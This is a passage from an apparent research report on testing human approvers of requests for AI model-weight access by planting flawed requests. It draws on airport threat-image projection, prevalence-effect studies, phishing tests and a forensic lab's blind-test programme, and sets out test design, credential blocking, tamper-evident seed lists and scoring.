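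Because nobody can observe a true score, the researchers used the split-half method. They analyzed 1,199,838 TIP events from 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019, when 2.9% of bags carried a projection. For each half-year, they sorted each screener's events by time, paired neighboring events, and randomly split each pair between two groups. They then calculated every screener's hit rate in each group and correlated the two sets of rates. If the scores were pure luck, the correlation would be near zero. They repeated the random split 10,000 times and averaged the results.

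This correlation gives the reliability of a score that uses only half the events. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, predicts the reliability of a longer test:

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, k is the new test's length divided by the original's, and r₂ is the predicted reliability. If the two halves correlate at 0.54, for example, the full set has a reliability of 1.08 / 1.54, or 0.70.

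The formula assumes that the added items measure the same thing as the originals, which might not hold for TIP because every projection appears in a different bag and screeners can improve or get worse over six months. The researchers therefore compared its predictions with reliabilities they had measured for up to 100 events per screener, and the two matched closely. They could then calculate how many events a screener needed in each half-year.

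| Half-year | Events for reliability 0.7 | Events for 0.8 | Events for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Fifth | 112 | 191 | 429 |
| Eighth | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

Raising the precision of scores from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many projections. The average screener saw 345 projections per half-year, which would have been enough for 0.8 in every period but not for 0.9 in any. Many screeners saw fewer, especially toward the end, when more of them worked part-time in other areas or on systems outside the study. In the last half-year, 82% saw too few for 0.8 and nobody saw enough for 0.9. If the airport had used that period's scores to decide who should retrain, most decisions would have rested on less evidence than is usually recommended.

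### Why better screeners made the scores less reliable

Screeners needed more events in later years because their average hit rate had risen to around 90%. Random error shrinks as hit rates approach 100%, but the differences between screeners shrank even more.

In an invented example, screeners' true hit rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Over 100 projections, chance alone adds a standard deviation of 4 points to each score, so reliability is 36 / (36 + 16), or 0.69. If the average rises to 90%, the true rates bunch together because nobody can score above 100%, and their standard deviation falls to perhaps 3 points. Chance now adds 3 points, and reliability falls to 9 / (9 + 9), or 0.5. Each score is more precise, but it is harder to tell one screener from another.

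The rise may have occurred because screeners became better at finding weapons through experience and training, because the airport selected better screeners, or because screeners came to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but many would still have stayed in use for a long time. The data could not separate recognition of the images from better detection, though only better detection would mean that passengers were safer. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

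The same problem probably explains much of an earlier, less encouraging result. Hofer and Schwaninger followed their 333 cabin screeners for seven months, with a projection on one bag in fifty, and compared hit rates on even and odd days. The correlation was 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for all seven. Correlations between successive periods ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. They concluded that the data were not reliable enough to assess individuals.

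Scores were much more reliable for checked baggage. The 74 screeners saw whole-bag images, and the correlation between their scores on even and odd days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. These images were harder, so scores were not bunched near the top. The cabin screeners, by contrast, had practiced on their own image library for several weeks before the study began. A whole-bag image also shows the item in the same bag and position every time, which removes one source of luck.

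Buser and colleagues fault the older study for not counting the events behind each score and for not correcting for splitting the data in half. The Spearman-Brown correction raises the cabin figure of 0.33 only to about 0.50, still short of 0.7. The later study showed that projected items can produce reliable scores if there are enough of them and they are hard enough, but it didn't show that the earlier airport's scores were reliable.

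### Whether the scores predict real detection

A screener with a reliably high score might be consistently spotting planted images because he recognizes signs that software inserted them, and be no better than his colleagues at finding a real bomb.

The researchers compared TIP scores with the results of covert tests at the same airport, which recruited people to carry real prohibited items through security. The analysis covered only items hidden in cabin baggage, since X-ray screeners are not responsible for items hidden on a passenger's body. In 1,184 tests, 468 screeners found the item 79% of the time. The researchers used each screener's TIP results from the six months before and after the test.

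Screeners with better TIP scores did better in the covert tests. For each standard deviation increase in TIP hit rate, a screener's odds of finding the real item were about 1.5 times as high (the paper's text gives 1.48 and its table 1.46). If an average screener has a 79% chance of finding the item, one a standard deviation better has about an 85% chance, and one a standard deviation worse about 72%. The researchers controlled for item type, checkpoint, machine and test difficulty.

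The difficulty of the test mattered much more than the screener's score. The odds of finding the item in the hardest group of tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest, which would lower a 90% chance to roughly 52%. Hindsight may explain some of this gap, because the quality-control team rated each test again after it knew the outcome. Even so, the results of planting bad requests will probably depend heavily on how hard the fakes are to spot.

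The study supports using TIP scores to compare screeners, but not to estimate how well they detect real weapons. Hit rates were higher in TIP than in the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of projections probably catches a smaller share of real weapons. The study also found an association between TIP and covert test results, but didn't quite show that TIP scores predict covert test results, because some of the TIP results came after the covert test. A screener who missed a real knife in the covert test and then discussed it with the quality-control team may have been more careful afterward.

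The other evidence is mixed. In a 2017 study summarized by Buser and colleagues, Mitroff and colleagues compared TIP scores with covert tests while testing whether a mobile game could predict how well screeners detect threats. They found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another, and concluded that the validity of TIP remained unclear. The larger study makes a real relationship more plausible. A few pass-or-fail tests per person measure ability very roughly, which can hide a real correlation. But the larger study comes from a single airport.

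Researchers still recommend covert tests because TIP assesses only how well screeners read X-rays, while a covert test can also show whether staff search bags and people properly. TIP's feedback can also mislead a screener who raises an alarm, because seeing that the software planted nothing may lead them to wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

### When the fakes look fake

The way the projections look probably contributes to the gap between TIP and covert tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 working screeners to rate a sample of 600 projections from their own airport. At least 12 screeners rated each image.

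They judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. In some, the software had put the item where it could not physically be, such as passing through the heel of a shoe, or had tilted it so that it seemed to float. Others had no such errors but showed something no terrorist would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse.

Most of the problems involved loose belongings. Raters found fault with 65% of projections onto items in trays, such as a jacket or a wallet, but only 8% of those onto bags. The joins were hardest to see in full, cluttered bags, because an X-ray often doesn't show which object lies above another.

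The 34% may overstate how many fakes a screener would recognize at work. The raters had an hour of instruction on what flaws to look for and could display a red frame around the planted item. They agreed for only 14% when asked simply whether an image looked artificial. But a gun in an unrealistically obvious place can help a screener who does not realize the image is fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues concluded that TIP hit rates probably overestimate the detection of real threats but remain useful for comparing screeners. They also warned that screeners could learn to look for the software's mistakes instead of weapons.

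### What baggage screening has that weight access lacks

TIP needs a very large number of decisions to compare individual screeners. At the airport in the 2025 study, 345 projections in six months would mean that the average screener looked at roughly 12,000 bags. If ten approvers shared 2,000 requests for model weights a year, and testers added bad requests at the airport's rate of 2.9%, each approver would see about six bad requests a year. Each would need about sixteen years to reach the 93 events that gave a reliability of 0.7 in the best half-year. A company could pool the results to learn about its approval process as a whole, but it could not use them to rank its approvers.

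Screening also has a clear right answer, because a screener who passes an image with a projected gun in it has made a mistake. Access requests can be harder to judge. A request for ninety days of access to run an afternoon's experiment may look excessive to one approver and harmless to another, particularly if the company's rules don't mention duration. Testers can avoid such disagreements by planting only requests that break a written rule. The hit rate would then show whether approvers enforce those rules, but not how they handle doubtful requests, which a clever thief would prefer to make.

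The hardest difference to remove is that a screener decides from what is on his screen, while a good approver looks beyond the request, for example by opening the project record or messaging the requester. Software can fake the whole screening test by changing one image. Testers who fake a request must also prepare the record and brief whoever sends the request, or careful approvers will notice gaps that a real insider with a real project would not leave.

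## Why rare bad requests are missed, and whether seeding helps

People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare than when it is common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Nearly every request for model weights is good, so there is reason to expect even conscientious approvers to miss many of the bad ones. The effect also suggests that planting bad requests could improve reviews as well as measure them, because planting them makes bad requests a little less rare.

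### The effect in the laboratory

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures crowded with overlapping, half-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. They also answered "nothing there" much faster when tools were rare. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with X-ray images of baggage, and the miss rate rose from 20% when half the bags contained a target to 46% when one in fifty did.

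*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) sets out the usual two-part explanation for why people miss rare targets. As targets become rarer, a searcher wants more evidence before calling anything a target and gives up the search sooner. Eye-tracking studies support the second part. According to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. An approver could likewise excuse an odd detail in a request, or approve the request without opening the project record.

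Demanding more evidence does not by itself lower d′, and studies disagree on whether rarity lowers it in some other way.

The shift is partly sensible. Suppose one request in a thousand is bad, and an approver notices a vague justification, which is ten times as common in bad requests as in good ones. The odds that this request is bad are then about 10 to 999, so approving it would be right about 99 times in 100. But if the company considers a theft of the weights a thousand times worse than a delayed experiment, it should want him to stop the request and ask. The approver hears complaints about delays and almost never learns of a theft, so he learns a threshold that suits him better than it suits the company.

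Some misses in these experiments happen because people who have answered "nothing there" dozens of times in a row press the wrong key. Chen and Howe report that when experimenters let people correct their last answer, the effect disappeared in easy searches but persisted in hard ones. An undo button might therefore help an approver who clicked too soon, but not one who judged the request to be fine. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether their answers were right, but it also raised false alarms.

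### Trained searchers

The first experiments used untrained people, but Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners read five sets of bag images, and banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. They detected a larger share of the objects in the fourth set, and some of the gain carried over to the fifth. Their false alarms also rose, but in this study so did d′, a measure of how well they could tell bags with banned objects from bags without them. Chen and Howe describe a similar result from a 2011 study of cytologists, who examine cervical smears for abnormal cells. A burst of abnormal smears made them more willing to report an abnormality and better at telling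 abnormal smears from normal ones, and both changes lasted for a while.

The best test in real work comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old cases, 50 with cancer and 50 normal, into a hospital's reading list over nine months. They gave each case a fictitious name and number and a plausible history, and blocked it from the official records. The 14 participating radiologists each saw about eight of these cases, and none reported recognizing one as a plant. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study.

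| | Cancers missed | Normal cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% of cases with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Study session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

All six readers in the study session found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in normal work, so those seven were visible to a reader who looked hard enough.

Rarity may not explain the whole gap. The two sets of readings also differed in setting, and the session readers knew that no patient depended on them, though Evans and colleagues reply that this should have made them less careful. A change of threshold alone doesn't quite fit the numbers either. The session readers had a d′ of about 1.8. With the same d′ and a threshold strict enough to wrongly flag only 20% of normal cases, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers, not the observed 30%. Fifty cases of each kind are too few to tell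 how much of the remaining difference is a real loss of discrimination.

The study's most useful lesson for companies is that they would have to plant bad requests in the ordinary queue to learn how often approvers catch them there. If a company instead gave its approvers a stack of requests in a training room, half of them bad, their hit rate would probably be higher than in ordinary work, as the radiologists' was in the study session.

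### Malicious emails

Checking images of bags and breasts is very different from reading a written request for signs of deceit. The closest experiment, Sawyer and Hancock's *Hacking The Human* (2018), had people do simulated clerical work on 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the participant's group. They were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. Sawyer and Hancock concluded that the better an automatic filter works, the rarer the remaining attacks become, and the more likely a person is to miss them.

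The experiment had only 33 students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), a post by a security company that sells phishing tests. If the three groups were equal, the 11 students in the 1% group faced three attacks each, or 33 in all. One student who fell for all three would raise the group's miss rate by nine percentage points. The 20% group faced 660 attacks, so its miss rate is far more certain. With only three groups, the experiment also provides little evidence about the shape of the curve relating miss rate to attack frequency.

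Attempts to confirm the result have had mixed success. Wei's (2023) master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, used real emails, and more of them, with phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. It found no significant difference between the groups in d′, threshold or misses. This is weak evidence against an effect, because people in the 1% group probably still saw few phishing emails. In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) found in one of three experiments that rarity can lower d′. But their participants were overconfident and detected phishing at close to chance levels throughout. In another of the experiments, a heavier load of emails made people less accurate even when half the emails were phishing.

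So there is probably a prevalence effect in reading too, since it appears so often in visual search, but its size is unknown. The students also had to judge a message mostly by how it looked, whereas an approver can open the project record. The effect should be weakest for checks he makes every time, such as confirming the project code, and strongest for checks he makes only when something looks wrong to him.

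### Tired approvers and unsuspecting ones

Long before this work, psychologists studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals over time. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those studies were fleeting, while a screener's image stays until she moves on. A radar operator whose mind wanders for ten seconds can miss the signal. Sawyer, in *Cyber Vigilance*, found the same weakness in people who monitor networks, who did worse when attacks were rarer and when events came faster.

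An approver whose mind wanders can reread a request for model weights, because it waits in the queue. If ten approvers share 2,000 requests a year, each handles about four a week, which is too few to tire him. Over months, though, he can come to expect that every request is fine. Fatigue and this expectation need different remedies. A tired approver does worse at the end of a long batch and recovers after a break. An approver who expects nothing wrong is just as likely to miss a bad request when he is rested, so shorter shifts won't help him.

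The radiologists are the best evidence for the second problem, because they read at their own pace and had worked for years in a field where about three cases in a thousand show cancer. Anthropic's testers, who refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, may have had both problems, because fifty harmless prompts are tiring and reassuring. An approver who saves up requests and clears twenty on a Friday afternoon could have both problems too.

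### Seeding as training

Approvers rarely expect a bad request, and seeding could counter this by giving them a reason to look and, as in airports, feedback on their mistakes. Judith Gelernter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded from her experiments that screeners should routinely see simulated threats.

The largest body of workplace data comes from phishing tests. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers 95 campaigns in which six institutions sent nearly three million fake emails. The median click rate was 25.1% in an institution's first five campaigns, 17.9% in the next five and 13.4% after that. Staff may have become more careful, or they may have learned to recognize the tests. The later campaigns also mostly took place in later years, when people may have known more about phishing anyway. The data include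 only fake emails, so they can't show whether staff clicked on fewer real phishing emails.

The laboratory evidence is less encouraging at the rates a company would use. Airports seed at rates as low as 1%, but people in the experiments miss the most targets in the rare condition, where the rate is 1% or 2%. Evans and colleagues raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1% and thought the change too small to affect the radiologists. In the bursts that helped, half of the cases contained a target, and Chen and Howe say the effect fades within a few dozen cases. An approver with four requests a week would take two months or more to see that many, so a drill every quarter might be enough. But nobody knows whether the effect fades with the number of cases or with time, because the experiments ran all the cases in a short period.

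Chen and Howe tested heavy, permanent seeding. In two experiments, each with 34 people, mostly students, participants looked for a rotated letter T or for fuzzy discs that resembled tumors. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images. In one arrangement, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements, as at a screening service in Victoria, Australia. In the other, one person read each image but also saw many extra images with planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target to 44%. Chen and Howe told participants about the planted targets, and a reviewer checked anything they flagged.

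Seeding probably raised the hit rate in both experiments. In the second, it also nearly tripled the false-alarm rate, to about 20%, and did not improve d′. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. But they compared seeding with adding a second reader, which is harder to beat than a single reader without seeds. Their verdict also depends on the consequences of a false alarm, which in breast screening means recalling a healthy woman for more tests. In weight access it may mean one message to a colleague. If seeding raised the false-alarm rate from 2% to 6%, a company with 2,000 requests a year would delay about 80 more good ones. It might accept that for a higher hit rate, even if its approvers became no better at telling good requests from bad.

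### Learning only the planted flaw

Approvers may also learn to catch only the kinds of bad request that testers plant. In the 2007 experiments, frequent appearances of one tool helped people find a rarer tool, but putting a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that was in 1%. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar pattern among players of a game who searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In a small study described by Innovations Report, 16 volunteers got better at spotting knives in X-rays, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers changed the size of the knives.

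If every planted request cites an expired project, approvers will probably start checking project dates and catch more expired projects. They may be no more likely to question a request from a stolen account, and could become less likely to if checking the date comes to feel like the whole review. Varying the flaws should help, and so might training approvers on ordinary requests. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* taught novices to recognize 14 categories of harmless item instead of weapons, and they could then search effectively for threats by noticing what didn't belong. An approver who knows what a normal evaluation request contains may notice an abnormal one without having seen its flaw before.

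### "This was not a test"

An approver who flags a request and learns that it was not a test could conclude that the request is safe, as an airport screener may conclude about a bag.

Suppose that 1,000 requests include 30 planted by testers, one real attempt at theft and 969 good ones. An approver with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% will flag about 24 planted requests and 48 good ones, and has an 80% chance of flagging the theft. Each request he flags has about a 33% chance of being a test and a 1.1% chance of being the theft. If the system then tells him it was not a test, the chance that it is the theft rises to about 1.6%.

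The message therefore makes theft slightly more likely, but it feels reassuring because it rules out the most common bad explanation. He will then nearly always find that the request was good. After a few years, he could reasonably come to believe that any request he flags is either a test or his own mistake. Yet 1.6% is sixteen times the rate among all requests, and with weights at stake, the request deserves a proper check.

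A screener needs to know at once whether a threat was planted because a passenger is waiting. An approver can usually wait, so a company could investigate every refused request in the same way, planted or not, and tell him the outcome only after the investigation ends. This would also catch real attempts that an approver refuses but doesn't report because he assumes they were tests.

### Whose hit rate it is

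Approvers may behave differently if they know about a seeding program. Whether that makes the measured hit rate misleading depends on what the company uses the rate for.

If the company plants requests all year, and approvers know this but can't tell a planted request from a real one, they will also examine requests from real thieves more carefully. The hit rate then describes the approval process as it actually runs, including the seeding. Adjusting it to remove the effect of expecting tests would make it less accurate, since approvers always expect them.

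The rate would probably overstate the hit rate of another office that has never had planted requests, or of the same office a year after the program ends. If approvers can spot the plants, it also overstates their hit rate on real requests while the program runs. The radiologists' results may have a mild form of this bias, because they had all given written consent to take part in a study. If that made them more careful, their usual miss rate was higher than 30%.

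If an auditor announces a month of testing, approvers will be watching for tests during that month. Their hit rate is therefore likely a ceiling for the other eleven months.

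## Designing a seeded request for weight access

Nobody appears to have published a test that planted bad requests among those sent to access approvers, so a company designing one has to borrow from other fields. The most useful model is a crime laboratory, the Houston Forensic Science Center. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center mixed 973 invented cases into its real ones between September 2015 and December 2018. A separate quality division prepared blood samples, drugs, fired bullets and fingerprints with known answers and submitted them as police evidence. Analysts had completed 901 of the cases by the end of 2018. The center judged all of these satisfactory, and analysts recognized 51 as tests.

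A seeded request for model weights must have a flaw that the approver can find and a correct answer that follows from a written rule. Nothing may mark the request as a test, and approving it must not grant any access.

### A rule and a findable flaw

If a company's policy requires only some justification, a tester can't tell whether approving a request whose stated purpose is "further analysis" was a mistake. The same request would clearly violate a policy that required every request to name an experiment.

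Testers also get their own answers wrong. Hundl and colleagues attribute every unexpected result in Houston to the way the quality division prepared the test. In one case it had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both. The US guidelines for drug-testing federal employees (Federal Register, 2023) require agencies to send laboratories blind samples along with real ones, and the supplier must first verify what the blind samples contain. If a laboratory reports something unexpected, an official has to find out whether the laboratory, the supplier or the person who sent the sample made the mistake.

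A colleague who knows the policy but not the intended answer can review the draft request first. If she can't name the rule it breaks, the tester should rewrite it.

The approver must also be able to find the flaw with the tools he has. Otherwise, missing it suggests a badly designed process rather than carelessness. A tester can check this by logging in with an ordinary approver's permissions, looking for the flaw, and counting the records she has to open.

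### Hiding the test

Houston's analysts recognized tests from very small details. Some noticed that the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, or that several blood kits had consecutive case numbers. One saw the quality division listed among the people who had held a piece of evidence. A firearms examiner correctly identified a test because she thought the gun smelled familiar, although she had never handled it.

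Approvers might recognize seeded access requests as tests if five are filed within a minute or if the project record was created that morning. The simplest way to avoid such clues is to copy a real request that approvers have already handled and change one thing to introduce the flaw. The copy should go to someone who didn't see the original. The requester has to be a real employee who agrees to the use of her name, since an approver who looks up an invented name in the staff directory won't find it.

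The Houston lab gives a Starbucks gift card to any analyst who correctly identifies a test and explains how, and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. Hundl and colleagues say the reward made analysts hyperaware of the program, but the analysts' reports also helped the quality division improve its fakes. Analysts identified 51 tests, about 6% of those completed. Of these, 31 were in the drugs section, where the rate was 11%. The true rates could be higher, because an analyst could recognize a test without reporting it. A company could let approvers record a suspicion that a request is a test, provided they still decide it as if it were real.

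### The execution block

In January 2010, Slovak border police hid two batches of plastic explosives in the bag of a passenger at Poprad-Tatry airport to test sniffer dogs. According to The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors*, a dog found them. Its handler took out one batch but left for another job and forgot the second, which flew to Dublin with the passenger. Three days later, Irish police raided the man's flat and arrested him. Irish officials and security experts quoted in HeraldNet's *Slovak security test ends with explosives on plane* thought it foolish to put real bomb parts in innocent people's luggage at all.

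The police used a real hazard and relied on one person remembering to remove it. A seeded request would repeat the mistake if approval issued a working credential that a tester then had to cancel. The block should instead be in the service that issues credentials, the last step before access. When a request reaches its quorum, the service checks whether the request's number is on a list of seeds. If it is, the service issues nothing and shows the approver the usual confirmation. If the service can't reach the list, it should issue no credentials until it can, even though that would delay some real work. In case this check fails, a separate program can watch for credentials issued against listed numbers and revoke them immediately. Testers should run an openly labeled request through the whole system before they plant any seeded ones.

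Adding a request to the list can only block its access, so nobody can get the weights that way. The block also ends the test at the approval, so the company learns nothing about later defenses, such as limits on copying files off a server. Houston accepted a similar restriction when it kept its test DNA profiles out of the national database, so its tests covered the analysis of DNA but not the search for a match.

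### Flaws from easy to hard

The table lists five flaws, roughly from easiest to hardest to find, and the rule each would break at an imaginary company.

| Flaw | Example | Rule it breaks | How the approver can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive scope or duration | Ninety days of access for an afternoon's test | Access lasts no longer than the stated task | Read the request |
| Unapproved destination | A server cluster whose name is one character different from an approved one | Weights go only to clusters on the approved list | Compare the name with the list |
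| Expired project | The project closed three weeks ago | Every request cites an open project | Open the project record |
| Requester without need | The requester has moved to another team | The requester currently works on the project | Check the project's staff and her present team |
| Purpose that doesn't match the data | A copy of the weights, to see how well a model answers medical questions | Weights are only for work that ordinary queries can't do | Read the experiment plan and judge what it needs |

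Software should make some of these checks, such as comparing a destination with a list or a project's end date with today's date, because people get bored with them. If the company automates these checks, requests that fail them will never reach an approver, and testers need only confirm that the software refuses those requests. Until then, testers can use these easy flaws to find out whether approvers look at requests at all.

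Testers have to record how hard each flaw is to find, or their results will be misleading. Suppose approvers catch 90% of easy flaws and 40% of hard ones. They will catch about 80% overall if testers plant 16 easy flaws and four hard ones in the spring, but only about 50% if testers plant four easy flaws and 16 hard ones in the autumn. A manager who saw only the totals would conclude that scrutiny had fallen sharply, even though only the mix of flaws had changed.

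Testers should rate a flaw's difficulty before submitting the request, because a flaw that everyone missed will look difficult afterward. They can count the records an approver has to open, or time a colleague who knows there is a flaw and has to find it. Testers may be tempted to make tests easy. *Blind testing in firearms*, a later paper on the Houston program, cites several scholars who found the declared tests common in forensic science too easy. The federal drug-testing guidelines, however, deliberately avoid borderline cases. Samples containing drugs must hold between 1.5 and 2 times the amount that triggers a positive result. An access request can likewise avoid borderline cases and still be hard, if its flaw takes work to find but is beyond dispute once found.

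### Good requests that look bad

Testers also need to plant good requests that look suspicious. An on-call engineer might ask for access at three in the morning to repair a crashed server, or a new employee might file her first request in clumsy English. A researcher might ask for thirty days of access because her experiment takes that long. Under the company's rules, an approver should grant all of these.

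Unless the test includes good requests that look strange, an approver can score well by refusing anything odd. Take the earlier approver with a d′ of about 2.5, who catches 80% of bad requests. If he also refuses 60% of the good requests that look strange, his d′ on strange-looking requests is only about 0.6. He is mostly reacting to strangeness, and a thief could get past him by writing an ordinary-looking request. This is unlikely to show up in ordinary logs, because few real requests are both strange and known to be good.

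Federal agencies that test employees for drugs must send labs blind samples amounting to at least 3% of the specimens they expect to collect, up to 400 a year. About 75% of these must contain no drugs, 15% must contain them, and 10% must show signs of tampering. A company with few requests may not be able to plant three good seeds for every bad one, but it should plant some good ones. The credential service has to block access for those too, since nobody intends to use it.

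### One request from start to finish

Ruth works in a company's internal audit department, which has no part in approving access. She takes a past request, in which a researcher asked to load a model's weights for an afternoon to study its internal workings, and changes the purpose to asking the model a set of medical questions. The new request cites a real experiment run by a colleague, Farid, who has agreed to lend his name. According to the experiment plan, which every approver can open, the questions will go through the ordinary query interface. The company allows access to weights only for work that queries can't do, unless its security team grants an exception. Ruth writes down the rule and the expected refusal, and rates the flaw as hard to spot.

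Farid needs something to say if an approver contacts him. In Houston, the quality division files requests under the names of police officers who have given permission, then notifies them so that they don't expose the test by failing to recognize the case. An access approver may send a message within minutes, so Ruth briefs Farid beforehand. If anyone asks why he needs the weights, he is to answer that the query interface is slow, which is not an exception under the policy.

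Owen, a company lawyer who neither approves access nor manages anyone who does, signs off on the test. He confirms that the request breaks the rule Ruth has named, that Farid consented, and that the block passed its trial run. Ruth reserves a request number, enters it on the seed list, and files the request on a Tuesday morning, when Farid is normally at work.

The system routes it to Ines, who is next in the rotation. She messages Farid to ask why he needs the weights, and he gives the agreed answer. She shortens the access from five hours to two, writes "confirmed with requester", and approves. The credential service finds the number on the seed list and issues no credentials.

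Two days later, Ruth asks Ines to talk through her last three decisions. She doesn't mention that one was a test, so that Ines can't adjust her account to fit it. Ines says the purpose seemed odd, but she knows Farid and his explanation sounded reasonable, so she didn't open the plan. Ruth then tells her about the test and shows her the rule and the relevant line of the plan. Ines objects that the policy is unclear about slow interfaces. Ruth would have to drop the request from the results if Owen agreed, but he doesn't, because only the security team could grant an exception. He does suggest clearer wording for the policy.

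### Scoring

Ines missed the flaw, but she did better than an approver who clicks without reading. To capture that difference, testers should record whether she refused, asked a question, or escalated to security, whether she finally approved, and her reasons.

| What the approver did | Hit or miss | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused and named the broken rule | Hit | He found the flaw |
| Refused for some other reason | Hit | He may have been lucky |
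| Refused and reported it to security | Hit, with escalation | A thief couldn't quietly try another approver |
| Asked about the flaw, then approved | Miss | He noticed but accepted a weak answer |
| Removed the flaw, then approved | Hit | He corrected the request |
| Approved without a question | Miss | He didn't look, or looked in the wrong place |

Shortening a request removes the flaw only if the flaw was its duration. Ines cut the request from five hours to two but left the real flaw in place, so her review counts as a miss.

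Suppose approvers refuse nine of 20 bad seeds, question the flaw in four others before approving them, and approve seven without comment. The hit rate is 45%, but they noticed a problem in 65% of the cases. Clearer rules about what counts as a good answer might turn those four approvals into refusals, while more training in spotting flaws would do little to change them.

A single verdict on each test can hide the failure that a company wants to find. In one of the Houston drugs cases, the police had ticked a box on the form to request fingerprint processing. A supervisor and an analyst both missed it, and the chance to look for prints was lost. The section judged cases by whether the analyst reported the expected drug, and Hundl and colleagues count this case among the 901 satisfactory ones. The center noticed the error when it reviewed the case, and gave a third person the job of looking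 for the tick.

### Who may know, and what the list must prove

In this example, Ruth, Owen, Farid and the engineer who maintains the block know that the request is a test. One senior member of the security response team also has to know, in case somebody raises an alarm. The approvers' managers should not know. *TIBER-EU* (2025), the European Central Bank's guidance for authorized attacks on financial firms, advises keeping the group that runs such a test as small as possible.

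The list records each seed's request number, expected decision, difficulty rating and the date Owen signed off on it. Ruth keeps the list where approvers can't open it. The credential service needs only the request numbers. It should look up a number only after the request has been approved, and it should log every lookup. An engineer who looked up a pending request could tip off the approver, but the log would show that he had looked it up.

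The list also has to be impossible to change later, because "it was only a test" is an obvious excuse for a thief. Qin Qisheng, a manager in a Chinese bank's technology center, found that the bank's system didn't record cash withdrawals made around midnight, and he took out more than a million dollars. As Chen reported in *Chinese bank's software chief jailed after finding way to withdraw US$1m*, he told his bosses that he had been testing security and that the money was just resting in his account. The bank believed him, but a court sentenced him to ten and a half years for theft. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank IT Manager Gets 10 Years for ATM Exploit*, he had made these withdrawals for over a year without telling his superiors, and had put some of the money in the stock market.

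A company can rule out this defense by counting a request as a test only if somebody listed it before filing it. Each time Ruth adds an entry, she computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and sends it to an outside auditor. She includes random text in the list so that nobody can confirm a guess about an entry by computing the fingerprint. When she later hands over the list, the auditor recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches the one she sent, which it won't if somebody has slipped in an entry since.

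Every few months, the auditor should compare the list with the approval log and the record of issued credentials. Every listed number should be in the log, and none should have a credential. Any other approved request that produced no credential needs an explanation, such as a canceled experiment or a fault in the block. If someone claims that an unlisted request was a test, the company should investigate it as a real one.

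### If an approver raises the alarm

If Ines had called security, the response team should have treated her report as real, because its reaction is also worth testing. Owen would have decided beforehand which steps a test must never lead to, such as calling the police or suspending Farid. Only one member of the team would have known about the test, and that person would have let the response run until it came close to one of those steps, then stopped it.

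He needs a way to prove that the alarm came from a test. When Slovak police telephoned Dublin to explain the explosives, their Irish counterparts said they couldn't be sure the call was official, and made the arrest anyway. They had reason to be careful, since an attacker would also want defenders to think they were watching an exercise. The responders should therefore check the request number against the seed list before they stand down. The list covers request numbers rather than people, so if they find that Farid's account also copied files overnight, they should keep investigating.

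Afterward, the testers should record when Ines reported the request, whom she told and what the team did. In a companion document, the ECB asks defenders to support their account of a simulated attack with evidence such as ticket numbers and the alerts it triggered. An approver who says she "would have reported it" should get credit for an escalation only if there is a ticket.

### Known-answer items in annotation work

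Companies that pay people to label AI training data have long mixed items with known answers in with the real ones. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes these "gold questions", also called honeypots or canaries, as one of the most popular ways to check annotators. In the project behind *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), at least a fifth of each annotator's judgments were on hidden test questions, and annotators saw an alert when they failed one. The researchers removed anyone who failed more than a set share, such as 20%, and ignored all their judgments.

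An AI company can't ignore an approval it has already acted on, but if an approver misses several easy seeds, someone should look again at the real requests he approved in the preceding months.

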